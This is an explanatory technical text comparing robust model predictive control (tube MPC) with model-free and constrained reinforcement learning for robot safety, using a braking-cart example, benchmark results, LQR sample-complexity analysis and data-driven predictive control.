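### Tube MPC

Model predictive control (MPC) accounts for these limits by planning ahead. At each step, the controller uses a model to find the sequence of inputs over the next N steps that minimizes an objective while satisfying the constraints. It applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. Robust MPC must find a plan that satisfies the constraints for every disturbance in the set.

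Consider the earlier system with these limits:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |w| ≤ 0.1, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5

If the controller plans a fixed sequence of inputs, the possible disturbances add up. After ten steps the state could be a whole unit away from the plan in either direction, so the only safe planned state is exactly zero. After eleven steps no planned state is safe. *Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković, 2016) uses nearly the same example and compares this kind of planning to a careless man crossing the street. The controller will see each disturbance and respond to it, but the plan doesn't account for this.

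At the other extreme, the controller could plan a separate response to every possible history of disturbances. Even if each disturbance takes only its two extreme values, there are more than a million histories over 20 steps. Raković calls this approach clearly intractable.

Tube MPC is a compromise in which the designer fixes a simple feedback rule in advance, so the controller only has to plan a single path. Raković dates the basic version, which he calls rigid tube MPC, to work with Mayne and others between 2002 and 2006, including a 2005 paper by Mayne, Seron and Raković in *Automatica*. For the system above, the method works as follows.

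The planner uses an imaginary state z that has no disturbance, so z(k+1) = z(k) + v(k), where v is the planned input. The real input adds a correction for the error e = x − z:

u = v − 0.5e

Subtracting the equation for z from the one for x gives

e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + w(k)

If the error is at most 0.2 in size, the next error is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is an invariant set for the error. No narrower interval is invariant, because a run of disturbances in the same direction can push the error towards 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which adds up to 0.2. Control theorists call the band of width 0.4 around the planned path a tube.

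The designer then tightens the constraints. The real state can be up to 0.2 away from the planned one, so the plan has to satisfy |z| ≤ 0.8 for the real state to satisfy |x| ≤ 1. The correction can use up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the input, so the planned input has to satisfy |v| ≤ 0.4. The designer does this once, before the robot moves. While the robot is running, the planner solves an ordinary MPC problem with the stricter limits.

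Suppose the robot is at x = 0.9 and its target is zero. This is above the planning limit of 0.8, but the plan may start anywhere within 0.2 of the real state, an option introduced by Mayne, Seron and Raković. The planner picks z = 0.7, the permitted point closest to the target, and plans the input −0.4. The controller adds a correction of −0.1 for the error of 0.2, so the robot applies −0.5. The planned next state is 0.3 and the real one is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the robot is still inside the tube.

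The designer has to know a linear model and a bound on w in advance. Given these, Raković and Mayne (2005) prove in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* that the real state satisfies the constraints and converges exponentially to the band around the target, which is −0.2 to 0.2 in this example. They describe the planning problem as only marginally more complex than in ordinary MPC.

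The designer can also improve the feedback rule. Here, a correction of −e would be better than −0.5e because it would keep the error within 0.1 without using more of the input. With a stronger correction, such as −1.5e, the error could again reach 0.2 and the controller would have to reserve 0.3 of the input. For systems with several states, Raković and Mayne use optimization to choose the feedback that leaves the most room for planning.

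### Why the plan stays feasible

Tightened constraints keep the robot safe as long as the planner finds a plan at every step. A plan of N steps can end just before an unavoidable crash, so the designer requires every plan to end in a terminal set. This set must lie within the tightened constraints and be invariant for the planning model under a simple local policy.

Suppose the planner has found inputs v(0), v(1), …, v(N−1) that bring the planned state into the terminal set, and the robot applies the first one. Whatever the disturbance was, the real state is now inside the tube around z(1). The planner can therefore reuse v(1), …, v(N−1) and add one input from the local policy, which keeps the planned state in the terminal set. This new plan may not be the best one, but it satisfies all the constraints, so the next problem also has a solution. The same argument applies at every later step.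 Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility.

The argument also proves stability if the designer chooses a terminal cost that, within the terminal set, falls at each step of the local policy by at least that step's stage cost. The reused plan then costs less than the old one by at least the stage cost of the step the robot just took, and the optimal plan costs no more than the reused one. The cost of the optimal plan is therefore a Lyapunov function.

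In the scalar example, the local policy v = −0.5z keeps |v| at or below 0.4 when |z| ≤ 0.8, and it halves z at every step. The whole range that the tightened constraints allow can therefore serve as the terminal set. The cart in front of the wall has momentum, so its terminal set has to be smaller. The simplest choice is the set of states in which the cart has stopped. But a 2 kg cart moving at 2 metres per second takes a second to stop, so a planner with a half-second horizon would limit it to 1 metre per second. If the terminal set also includes states in which the cart is moving but still has room to brake, the planner can use a shorter horizon or a higher speed.

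A fixed tube is wider than necessary at the start of a plan, because the robot's current state is known and the error after one step can be at most 0.1. *Robust and adaptive MPC* (Richards, 2023) describes a version that tightens the constraints gradually. In the scalar example, the limits on z would be 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on, approaching 0.8. However, this version also requires the terminal set to be invariant under disturbances. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) explains that with a fixed tube the designer can ignore disturbances when choosing the terminal set, because the error always stays in the tube.

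For nonlinear robots, the tube's size may have to change along the plan. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) adds this size to the state as a single number with an upper limit. The proof of recursive feasibility follows the same idea, using a feedback rule that keeps the real robot close to the previous plan.

### The price of conservatism

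At 2 metres per second, worst-case planning makes every cart start braking 1 metre from the wall, although a 1 kg cart needs only half that distance. The other half metre is extra margin from conservative planning, and it depends on the designer's knowledge as well as the cart. If the designer knew only that the mass was at most 4 kg, even a 1 kg cart would have to start braking 2 metres from the wall.

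Feedback can reduce this loss without any estimate of the mass. Suppose the policy brakes fully whenever the distance to the wall is no more than a 2 kg cart's stopping distance, v²/4, and releases the brake otherwise. A 1 kg cart slows down faster than a 2 kg cart, so the brake soon releases, and the cart coasts until it needs to brake again. If the controller switches fast enough, the cart follows the 2 kg cart's braking curve and stops right at the wall. It takes 1 second to cover the last metre, compared with 0.75 seconds for a policy that knows the mass, so the loss is now a quarter of a second instead of half a metre.

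The usual complaint about robust methods is that they perform poorly. Brunke and colleagues explain that a cautious uncertainty set produces a large tube and therefore tight constraints, which the planner must satisfy before it can reduce the cost. In Raković and Mayne's numerical example, the two states have upper limits of 1.85 and 2, and each is subject to disturbances of up to 0.5. With the feedback gains they give, the planner can use only half of each state limit and about 63% of the input.

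Part of this caution is unavoidable, because any policy that starts braking later than the heaviest cart requires will crash some of the carts the designer considers possible. In the scalar example, disturbances of 0.5 would leave the planner no room, but a slightly larger disturbance would overpower the robot's input under any policy.

The method can also add caution. Suppose the designer treats the cart's unknown mass as an additive disturbance around a 1.5 kg model. If the planner allows at every step for the model's errors under full braking, it has to plan for a coasting cart that speeds up by 0.07 metres per second every tenth of a second, which no cart would do. Representing the uncertain mass directly, for example with a set of models as in *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC*, can avoid this, but it makes the planning problem harder. Raković lists several later kinds of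 tube, including homothetic tubes, which change size along the plan, and the elastic tubes he worked on in 2015 and 2016.

Another complaint is that the bounds are hard to obtain. Richards lists the need to characterize the disturbance set among the drawbacks of tube MPC, along with suboptimal plans and fewer states from which the planner can find a solution. Although a designer can weigh a cart, nobody can measure in advance the strongest gust that a drone will meet. If the designer chooses a very wide bound to be safe, no plan may satisfy the tightened constraints.

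Control theorists reply that leaving out the bound doesn't remove the uncertainty. Raković points out that ordinary MPC can be fragile, since a controller that is stable in the model may lose stability under disturbances. His advice is to "ensure robustness by design rather than hoping to get it for free". Although Brunke and colleagues make the complaint about performance, they also write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem. Another method may need different assumptions, but it can't give a guarantee without any. The reply is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't justify keeping a range of 1 to 2 kg after the first touch of the brake has provided data to narrow it.

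## What does reinforcement learning assume when it has no model?

Reinforcement learning can improve a policy without an equation for the dynamics, because it can run the policy and measure the result. Researchers call a method model-free if it never builds a model of the dynamics f, and model-based if it learns one. The term "model-free" describes only the algorithm, and the designer still supplies a good deal of knowledge, usually including a simulator built on equations of motion.

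### A gradient without the dynamics

The policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, written θ. Given a state, it outputs a probability for each possible input, and the program samples an input from these probabilities. To improve the policy, the program needs the gradient of the average cost J, which is how much J changes when each number in θ changes slightly. J depends on how the robot responds to its inputs, so calculating the gradient seems to require f.

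It doesn't, and the reason is visible in the probability of a whole run:

P(run) = P(x(0)) × π(u(0) | x(0)) × T(x(1) | x(0), u(0)) × π(u(1) | x(1)) × …

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the starting distribution and every transition probability T drop out when the program differentiates. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

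∇J = E[cost of the run × sum over k of ∇ log π(u(k) | x(k))]

where E is the average over runs of the current policy. The program estimates this average by running the robot many times, then moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. Schoellig and colleagues name REINFORCE as the standard basic algorithm of this kind.

Suppose the cart approaches the wall at 2 metres per second and brakes either late, 0.6 metres from the wall, or early, 1 metre from it. The policy's only parameter, p, is the probability of braking late. The cost is the distance left in metres when the cart stops, or 10 for a crash. A 1 kg cart stops 0.1 metres from the wall if it brakes late and 0.5 metres away if it brakes early. With p = 0.5, each late run contributes 0.1 × (1/0.5) = 0.2 to the estimate and each early run contributes 0.5 × (−1/0.5) = −1. These average −0.4, which is the rate at which the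 mean cost changes with p, so the program raises p.

For a 2 kg cart, early runs cost 0 and late runs cost 10. The same calculation gives +10, and the program lowers p. It never uses the mass or the stopping-distance formula, because the recorded costs already reflect both. However, half of the heavy cart's runs at p = 0.5 hit the wall. If p were zero from the start, no cart would crash, but the program would have no late runs to learn from, and a light cart would keep wasting half a metre.

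### Value functions and actor-critic methods

An estimate from a single run is noisy. In the example, a late run of the light cart contributes 0.2 and an early one −1, so even the signs differ. Subtracting the average cost, 0.3, from each run's cost makes the two contributions equal, at (0.1 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.4 for a late run and −(0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.4 for an early one. The subtraction doesn't change the average contribution because the logarithmic terms average to zero under the policy.

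In a longer task, the cost to subtract depends on the state, since a cart close to the wall has a different expected remaining cost from one far away. A value function V(x) gives this expected cost for each state x. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and use the critic to estimate whether a run went better or worse than expected.

The critic also learns without a model. After a step from x to x′ with cost l, the program updates

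V(x) ← V(x) + α (l + γ V(x′) − V(x))

where α is a step size. If the current estimates are V(x) = 0.8 and V(x′) = 0.5, the step cost 0.1 and γ is 1, the step suggests a value of 0.6 for x. With α = 0.5 the new estimate is 0.7. A designer who knew f could average over all the states that might follow x. The update uses one recorded next state instead, and over many visits the records approximate the average.

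Some methods learn an action-value function Q(x, u), the expected remaining cost after taking input u in state x and following the policy from then on. If Q is accurate, the program can choose the input with the lowest Q without predicting where it leads. Finding that input is easy when there are only a few to compare but hard when the inputs are a continuous range of forces, which is one reason robot learning mostly uses actor-critic methods. The most common is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, because the gradient comes from runs of the old policy and is reliable only for policies close to it. The program has to collect new runs after each update, so these methods need a lot of data.

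None of this provides a guarantee, and Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". A value function resembles a Lyapunov function in giving each state a number, and in MPC the optimal cost can serve as both. But a control theorist proves that a Lyapunov function decreases from every state in some region, whereas a critic is fitted to the states the robot visited. Rare failures are a particular problem. A failure that occurs in one run out of a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of a thousand runs, and the gradient then contains no information about it.

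### What the designer still supplies

Designers have to write the reward, and a good reward contains a lot of knowledge about the task. Schoellig and colleagues train a policy to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it. Their reward multiplies three factors, with one largest when the pole is upright, one when the cart is near the centre and one when the pole is turning slowly. Rewarding only a balanced pole would set the same goal, but a policy that starts with random pushes might almost never earn that reward.

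The choice of state matters just as much. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, normally gives the policy joint measurements and compass and distance readings. When small camera images replaced these, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, even without a safety constraint. Designers of real robots also have to consider what the hardware can measure. The robot in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning with Selective Adversarial* (2026) can't measure its body's velocity directly, so the designers set the velocity inputs to zero and gave the policy a history of observations from which to infer it.

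They also choose the inputs. The pole-balancing policy can only push left, push right or do nothing. Humanoid policies typically work through a conventional feedback controller on each joint, so the learned part relies on some control theory.

Most algorithms assume that someone returns the robot to a starting state after each run. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need people for supervision or resets. A simulator can be reset without these demands. Because the reset undoes every crash, it also makes the simulated world ergodic, an assumption Moldovan and Abbeel found unrealistic for helicopters.

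Network size and training settings are also prior knowledge, because they come from earlier experiments. Tomilin and colleagues changed a single PPO setting, the limit on each update, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a task where a robot pushes a block, this raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a competing method. Finding this setting on a real robot would involve many more crashes.

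The largest piece of prior knowledge is the simulator. It contains equations for the robot's links, joints, motors and contacts, so its designer may have written down more physics than an MPC designer would. An MPC planner needs a model simple enough to optimize over at every step, and a bound on the model's error. Because a policy gradient needs only sampled runs, the simulator can include foot impacts or motor delays, and nobody has to bound its error.

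### Domain randomization as an uncertainty set

Designers usually deal with the simulator's errors by domain randomization, training the policy on many simulated robots that differ at random. They write the dynamics with a list of parameters ξ, such as mass, friction and motor delay, and choose a range for each:

S = {f_ξ : aᵢ ≤ ξᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every parameter i}

This is an uncertainty set like those in robust control. For the cart, the set is a single range of masses, from 1 to 2 kg.

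*MASH* (2025) used this method to train a humanoid to walk. The friction coefficient varied from 0.1 to 1.2, the mass of each link from 0.9 to 1.13 times its nominal value, and the centre of mass by 3 centimetres either way. Motor delays went up to 3 milliseconds, and random pushes up to 20 newtons. Gravity varied from 9.78 to 9.83 metres per second squared, about the difference between the equator and the poles. On the real robot, the policy produced a regular walking gait with a cycle of about 0.6 seconds. This shows that the policy transferred to the hardware, but it is little evidence of how often the robot would fall on other floors.

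Such policies train on a large amount of simulated experience. The humanoid policy in *Multi-Gait Learning* trained for up to 40,000 rounds of simulated runs and then ran on the hardware without further training. In *MorFiC* (2026), each policy for a four-legged robot trained on 400 million time steps, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel. At the simulator's 0.005 seconds per step, that is about 23 days of motion, which a laptop graphics processor completed in roughly two hours. Friction varied from 0.5 to 1.25, and every 15 seconds a push changed the robot's velocity by up to 1 metre per second.

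Some of the ranges come from measurements. *Booster Gym* (2025) timed a real humanoid's response to joint commands and trained with delays of 0 to 20 milliseconds. A cart moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so a policy trained without the delay would brake slightly late every time. Other ranges seem to depend heavily on judgement. *MASH* varies the stiffness gain of the joint controllers by 5% either way, while *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) varies it from 80 to 500. *Push the Limit* (2026), on sprinting with a full-scale humanoid, adds or removes up to 5 kg and mixes rough ground, waves and slopes. The ranges needn't agree, because the robots and their tasks differ, but a designer can't simply look up the right ones.

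The set also covers less than its ranges suggest. Training optimizes the average over the sampled robots, and few samples lie near the corners of the set. If three parameters determine how dangerous a robot is, only one sampled robot in a thousand is in the worst tenth of all three ranges. *MASH* varies eleven parameters, and only one sampled robot in a hundred billion would be in the worst tenth of all eleven. No choice of ranges covers an effect missing from the simulator. For example, a set defined only by mass and friction doesn't include a cart whose brake weakens as it heats up.

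Widening the ranges reduces performance, as it does in robust control. A policy with memory can avoid some of this loss. If it receives the last few speeds as well as the current one, it can learn to brake gently and then adjust to how quickly the cart slows. This is close to adaptive control, except that nobody has written the update rule or proved that it is stable. Domain randomization therefore reaches only safety level I.

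### Adding safety to the objective

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and a bad choice results in either an unsafe policy or a robot that hardly moves. A policy can still earn more total reward by violating constraints, so a penalty also reaches only level I.

#### Letting the algorithm set the price

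A CMDP replaces the chosen penalty with a budget B on the expected safety cost, J_c. Lagrangian methods minimize

J + λ (J_c − B)

where the multiplier λ acts as the price of a violation. Between policy updates, the program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − B))

The price rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is below it. The step size η determines how quickly.

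For the cart with an unknown mass between 1 and 2 kg, if the crash penalty λ is at most half a metre of unused space, the best policy brakes at 0.5 + λ metres and crashes with probability 1 − 2λ. A budget of 0.1 crashes per run therefore requires λ = 0.45. If the program starts with λ = 0 and a step size of η = 0.2, and finds the best policy after each change in λ, the crash probabilities in the first five rounds are 100%, 64%, 42%, 29% and 22%. They approach the budget from above, so every policy along the way exceeds it. With η = 0.9, λ jumps to 0.81 after the first round, and the cart brakes at a full metre for four rounds before λ falls to 0.45.

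Some algorithms reduce this overshoot by adjusting λ with a PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering that responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. But even after λ settles, the method is at level I, because a tenth of the carts still hit the wall.

#### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017 to keep the policy near its budget during training as well. Brunke and colleagues explain that CPO relies on a bound linking the difference in expected cost between two policies to how differently they act, averaged over states. This bound lets CPO use data from the old policy to predict the safety cost of a new one close to it. At each update, CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the old policy and within the budget. If there are none,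 it ignores the reward and reduces the safety cost as fast as it can.

For the cart, CPO could start with a policy that brakes at 1 metre, move the braking point towards 0.95 metres in small steps, and stop there. Its predictions come from samples and approximations, so Brunke and colleagues credit it with near constraint satisfaction at each update, again at level I. They also describe related methods that use Lyapunov functions to turn the budget for a whole run into a condition on each state. These methods need more prior knowledge, because their starting policy must already meet the constraints.

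CPO's recovery step can leave the robot safe but unable to do its task. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, construct a small example in which the robot earns its reward by entering a second state, where one of two actions is unsafe. The best policy enters and picks the safe action. As long as the policy sometimes picks the unsafe one, CPO never makes entering more likely, because that would raise the expected cost. Their remedy requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. They prove that an idealized version converges to zero cost when the number of states is finite and a zero-cost policy exists. The algorithm they run approximates that version with estimated gradients, so the proof doesn't cover it.

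#### Safety critics

A safety critic learns the probability that a run will end in failure after a given input, and the program rejects inputs for which this probability is too high. The critic needs only a label for each state, failed or not. Every recorded run of the cart from 0.3 metres at 2 metres per second ends in a crash, so the critic can learn from data where a crash becomes unavoidable.

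The critic learns to predict danger by training on crashes, and it can be wrong about states that are rare in its data. One method that Brunke and colleagues describe trains the critic in simulation and reuses it for a similar task. Another learns a separate recovery policy that takes over when the critic predicts danger. A more cautious version trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Brunke and colleagues put all of them at level I because the safety check depends on a learned function.

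#### Robust and adversarial training

Robust MDPs require the program to find the worst case in the uncertainty set. This is hard for a complicated robot, so designers restrict the set to classes of models they can handle. Adversarial training approximates the search by alternately training two networks, one that controls the robot and one that applies disturbances to make it fail.

If crashes count in the cost, an adversary that can choose the cart's mass would soon settle on 2 kg, and the policy would learn to brake at 1 metre. Random sampling would rarely produce a cart that heavy. But an adversary finds only the failures it has learned to cause, and a different one may find others. Some researchers therefore train against a population of adversaries, which makes the policy harder for new ones to exploit. An early form of robust reinforcement learning reproduced the solutions of H∞ control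 for linear systems. Later methods mostly drop assumptions such as linearity. According to Brunke and colleagues, they also give up theoretical guarantees and test their robustness by experiment instead, which again puts them at level I.

### How often do trained policies break their limits?

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to compare such methods on the same tasks. Simulated robots move around an arena towards goals, push blocks or drive in circles, and receive a cost signal when they enter hazards. Safety Gymnasium followed in 2023 with more tasks. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) says both are meant to test whether a robot can learn its task without sacrificing safety during training.

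Wagner and colleagues ran eleven methods on Safety Gymnasium with a budget of zero. In the harder version of the Goal task, a simple robot called Point has to reach goals in an arena full of hazards. These are averages from the last 50 episodes of training, after 20 million steps:

| Method | Reward | Safety cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
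| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

None of the methods came close to meeting its budget, and the safest policy in the table earned a negative reward. Results were better on easier tasks, such as one where a simulated car had to drive in a circle without leaving its area and SB-TRPO completed 99% of episodes without a violation. Results varied considerably across each method's five training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

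Tomilin and colleagues tested policies after training, with a looser cost limit. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, then measured the final policy over 128 episodes. They called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25, which allows an average of almost 25 unsafe steps per episode on tasks where each unsafe step costs 1. PPO without any constraint met the limit in 12% of cases, PPO with a fixed penalty in 50%, and PPO with a Lagrangian in 96%, although the Lagrangian version failed to reach high rewards. FOCOPS met the limit in 83% of cases with better rewards. No method was best across all tasks.

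Safety constraints don't always reduce reward by much. In one episode of the easiest Goal task, unconstrained PPO drove through the hazards and reached 33 goals. A constrained policy avoided most of the hazards and reached 31.

### Does meeting a budget make a robot safe?

Wagner and colleagues argue that an expected budget is the wrong target when a violation means catastrophe, because even one collision with a person is unacceptable. In their results for the Goal task, SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 is within the usual Safety Gymnasium budget of 25, but 32% of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes must have averaged a cost of about 56. When Wagner and colleagues gave the competing methods a budget of 15 instead of zero, the policies on the easier tasks became much less safe and earned little extra reward.

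Defenders of budgets can reply that violating many constraints isn't catastrophic, and that battery use and joint wear, for example, can reasonably be limited on average. Wagner and colleagues accept budgets for these. Defenders can also reply that failures in a simulator harm nobody, so a method that crashes many simulated carts may still produce a good policy for a real one. Wagner and colleagues rely on this argument too, since they assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting where violations are contained, and they leave safe exploration out of their scope.

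That is a good defence of crashes during training, and it explains why model-free learning has worked so well for walking robots. But it doesn't apply to robots that have to learn on their own hardware, or to violations that remain after training. Even CPO, which prioritises safety, broke the limits in 14% of its Goal episodes in the same simulator it had trained in. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when deploying such a policy on a real robot.

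## How much data does prior knowledge save?

A designer who knows the cart's equation of motion can estimate its mass from a tenth of a second of braking. The policy-gradient program doesn't have this equation and has to crash a 2 kg cart in about half of its first runs to learn to brake early.

The table compares five approaches that rely differently on prior knowledge and data. It follows a larger table by Schoellig and colleagues and adds a row for robust MPC based on Brunke and colleagues' description.

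| Method | Known in advance | Learned | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC | Nominal model, bound on its error, stabilizing feedback rule | Nothing | None, once the bound is known | Constraints hold for every error within the bound |
| Identified linear model | Dynamics are linear, at least locally | The model's coefficients, with error bounds | Inputs and states varied enough to determine every coefficient | Stability; constraints hold always or with a stated probability |
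| Direct data-driven control | Dynamics are linear and controllable | No model; recordings take its place | One varied recording, longer for a longer planning horizon | Stability and constraint satisfaction, with bounded noise |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Reward, states and inputs; sometimes part of the model | A dynamics model, usually with a policy or value function | Trial and error, typically less than without a model | Only what added safety methods provide |
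| Model-free reinforcement learning | Reward, states and inputs; usually a simulator | A policy, a value function or both | The most trial and error | None of its own |

Each guarantee holds only if the assumptions in the second column are true of the robot. The table gives no amounts of data because they depend on the robot, the noise and the accuracy required. Theorists derive rates using a problem simple enough for methods from both control theory and reinforcement learning.

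### The linear-quadratic regulator

In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

stage cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The state x is a list of n numbers, and the input u is a list of d numbers. The matrix A describes how the state changes without any input, B how the input affects the state, and w is random noise. Q and R set the penalties for being away from the target and for using the input. There are no constraints. If the designer knows A and B, a standard equation gives the best policy, u = −Kx, where K is a d × n table of gains.

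The motor-driven cart that must hold a set speed fits this form. Its state is the speed error, A is 1 and B is 1/m. If the stage cost is x² + u², the best gain is 0.62 for a 1 kg cart and 0.78 for a 2 kg cart. Using the 1 kg cart's gain on the 2 kg cart raises the long-run cost by only about 3%. Because the cost is nearly flat around the best gain, a small error in the gain has little effect on it, unlike a small braking error near a wall.

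### How many experiments does a linear model need?

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analyse a designer who knows that the system is linear but doesn't know A or B. The designer runs N separate experiments, each starting from x = 0 with random inputs, and fits A and B by least squares. The next step is to bound the error of the fit. The designer then computes a policy that stabilizes every system within that bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for N large enough, the extra cost relative to the best possible policy is at most

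C √((n + d) log(1/δ) / N)

where C depends on the system. Halving this bound takes four times as many experiments.

The dependence on n + d arises because A and B together contain n(n + d) unknown numbers, and the analysis takes n measurements from each experiment, using a single transition. A drone with 12 states and 4 inputs has 192 unknowns and yields 12 measurements per experiment, so 16 experiments give as many equations as unknowns. Noise raises the number needed, and the bound on the fit's error requires at least 8(n + d) + 16 log(4/δ) experiments, which is 199 for this drone at 95% confidence.

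That figure is conservative, partly because the analysis discards all but the last transition of each experiment to keep the data independent. For practical use, Dean and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates data from the fitted model and refits the model, then measures how much the results vary. In their simulations, the bootstrap estimates were about twice the true errors.

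The constant C can matter more than the dimension. A system that strongly damps every push is easy to control, but its response soon disappears in the noise, so A is hard to estimate. An unstable system amplifies each push, so A is easy to estimate but the system is hard to control. Dean and colleagues' bound is best for systems between these extremes.

The robust method of Dean and colleagues also avoids an instability that more data is slow to remove. Suppose the true system is x(k+1) = 1.01x(k) + u(k), so the state grows by 1% per step without control, and the objective penalizes the input a thousand times as heavily as an equal deviation in the state. If the designer estimates 0.9 instead of 1.01, the model predicts that the state will shrink on its own. The best feedback gain for that model is about 0.005, but any gain below 0.01 leaves the true system unstable. In a similar simulation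 with three states, Dean and colleagues found that policies that ignored the estimation error were often unstable even with plenty of data, while the robust method found a stabilizing policy from few experiments.

Assuming linearity also saves data by making exploration easier. Dean and colleagues point out that in LQR one can learn the dynamics from anywhere in the state space. If the cart's response to a push is linear, the robot can learn from gentle pushes at low speed what hard pushes at high speed would do, without approaching danger. The assumption saves the most data where experiments are most dangerous, but the robot then relies on it in conditions where nobody has tested it.

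### Does leaving out the model cost data?

Both traditions can use the knowledge that a system is linear. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two methods that do. The model-based method applies random inputs, fits A and B, and computes the gains K as if the fit were exact. The model-free method, the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, searches for K directly. Each method gets N runs of T steps.

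The table shows how the extra cost scales. The last column compares the number of runs needed for the same extra cost when n = 12, d = 4 and T = 50. It leaves out all constant factors, so it shows how the gap scales but doesn't predict the results of any particular experiment.

| Method | Extra cost after N runs | Relative number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage | d²n/N | 4 |
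| Policy gradient, exact value function | T d n²/N | 600 |
| Policy gradient, almost no baseline | T² d n³/N | 360,000 |

A baseline is the expected cost the program subtracts to reduce noise. The advantage is an input's expected cost minus the average for that state. Tu and Recht assume the program has the exact advantage or value function, which it would have to estimate from data, so the two middle rows make the model-free method look better than it would in practice. They also prove that no method of choosing linear policies can scale better than nd/N on these problems, so the fitted model is optimal up to a constant factor.

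The model-free method needs much more data even though it has fewer numbers to learn. The drone's gain table has 48 entries, while A and B together have 192. At every step the robot records all 12 numbers of its next state. Least squares treats each number as a separate measurement of the dynamics, while REINFORCE reduces them to one cost and looks for a correlation between that cost and the random variations it added to the inputs. Without a good baseline, each cost also includes noise from all the later steps of the run, which produces the factors of T.

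Tu and Recht find a similar gap when the policy is fixed and the program only has to estimate its value function. For any linear system that the policy stabilizes, a standard model-free estimator is less accurate than a fitted model once the recording is long enough. In one family of systems, the model-free estimator's squared error is larger by a factor of at least order n.

These results compare particular algorithms in the limit of large amounts of data. The policy-gradient comparison covers only stable systems with no cost on the input, which Tu and Recht chose because policy gradient is guaranteed to reach the best policy there. They also cite other researchers' example of decision problems in which every model-free method needs exponentially many samples in the horizon, while a model-based method needs far fewer. These findings support the common view that models save data when their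 form is correct, but they don't establish how much data a model saves on a walking robot, whose dynamics are nonlinear.

### Control from raw recordings

A designer can also use the knowledge that a system is linear without fitting a model. Suppose the speed-holding cart weighs 2 kg and the designer has two one-second recordings:

- It starts at 0 metres per second, the motor pushes with 1 newton, and the cart ends at 0.5 metres per second.
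- It starts at 0.5 metres per second, the motor does nothing, and the cart ends at 0.5 metres per second.

We can predict what happens when the cart starts at 1 metre per second and the motor pushes backwards with 2 newtons, without using the cart's mass in the calculation. We multiply the first recording by −2 and the second by 2, then add them. The combined recording starts at 1 metre per second, has a push of −2 newtons, and ends at zero. This is correct because a push of 2 newtons slows a 2 kg cart by 1 metre per second each second.

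Willems' fundamental lemma extends this to longer sequences. If one recording of a linear system's inputs and outputs is varied enough, the weighted sums of its overlapping L-step windows are exactly the L-step sequences the system could produce.

The lemma has two main conditions besides linearity. The system must be controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. The input must also be persistently exciting. For a system with a single input and n states, this means that the recording contains enough input windows, each L + n steps long, that are not weighted sums of one another. A recording of a coasting cart fails this condition however long it lasts, because the input is always zero.

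Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) uses the lemma in place of the model in MPC. At each time step, the planner looks for weights that make the first few steps of the weighted sum match the robot's most recent inputs and measurements, so that the plan starts from the robot's current state. The weights must also make the remaining steps satisfy the constraints and minimize the objective function.

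Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated car that has to reach a target position. The car has one input and two states, position and speed, but the controller measures only position. It plans 20 steps ahead and uses the last 4 steps to fix the starting state. The windows in the test for persistent excitation are therefore 20 + 4 + 2 = 26 steps long, and the recording must contain at least 26 of them. The first window takes 26 samples and each later one adds a single sample, so the minimum is 26 + 25 = 51. For m inputs, s states, a horizon L and a past window P, the general formula is

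N ≥ (m + 1)(L + P + s) − 1

On flat ground the car's dynamics are exactly linear, and the simulation results match the lemma. With far fewer than 51 samples, the planner finds no solution. With 51 samples, the car behaves as it does under MPC with the exact model, and more data brings no improvement.

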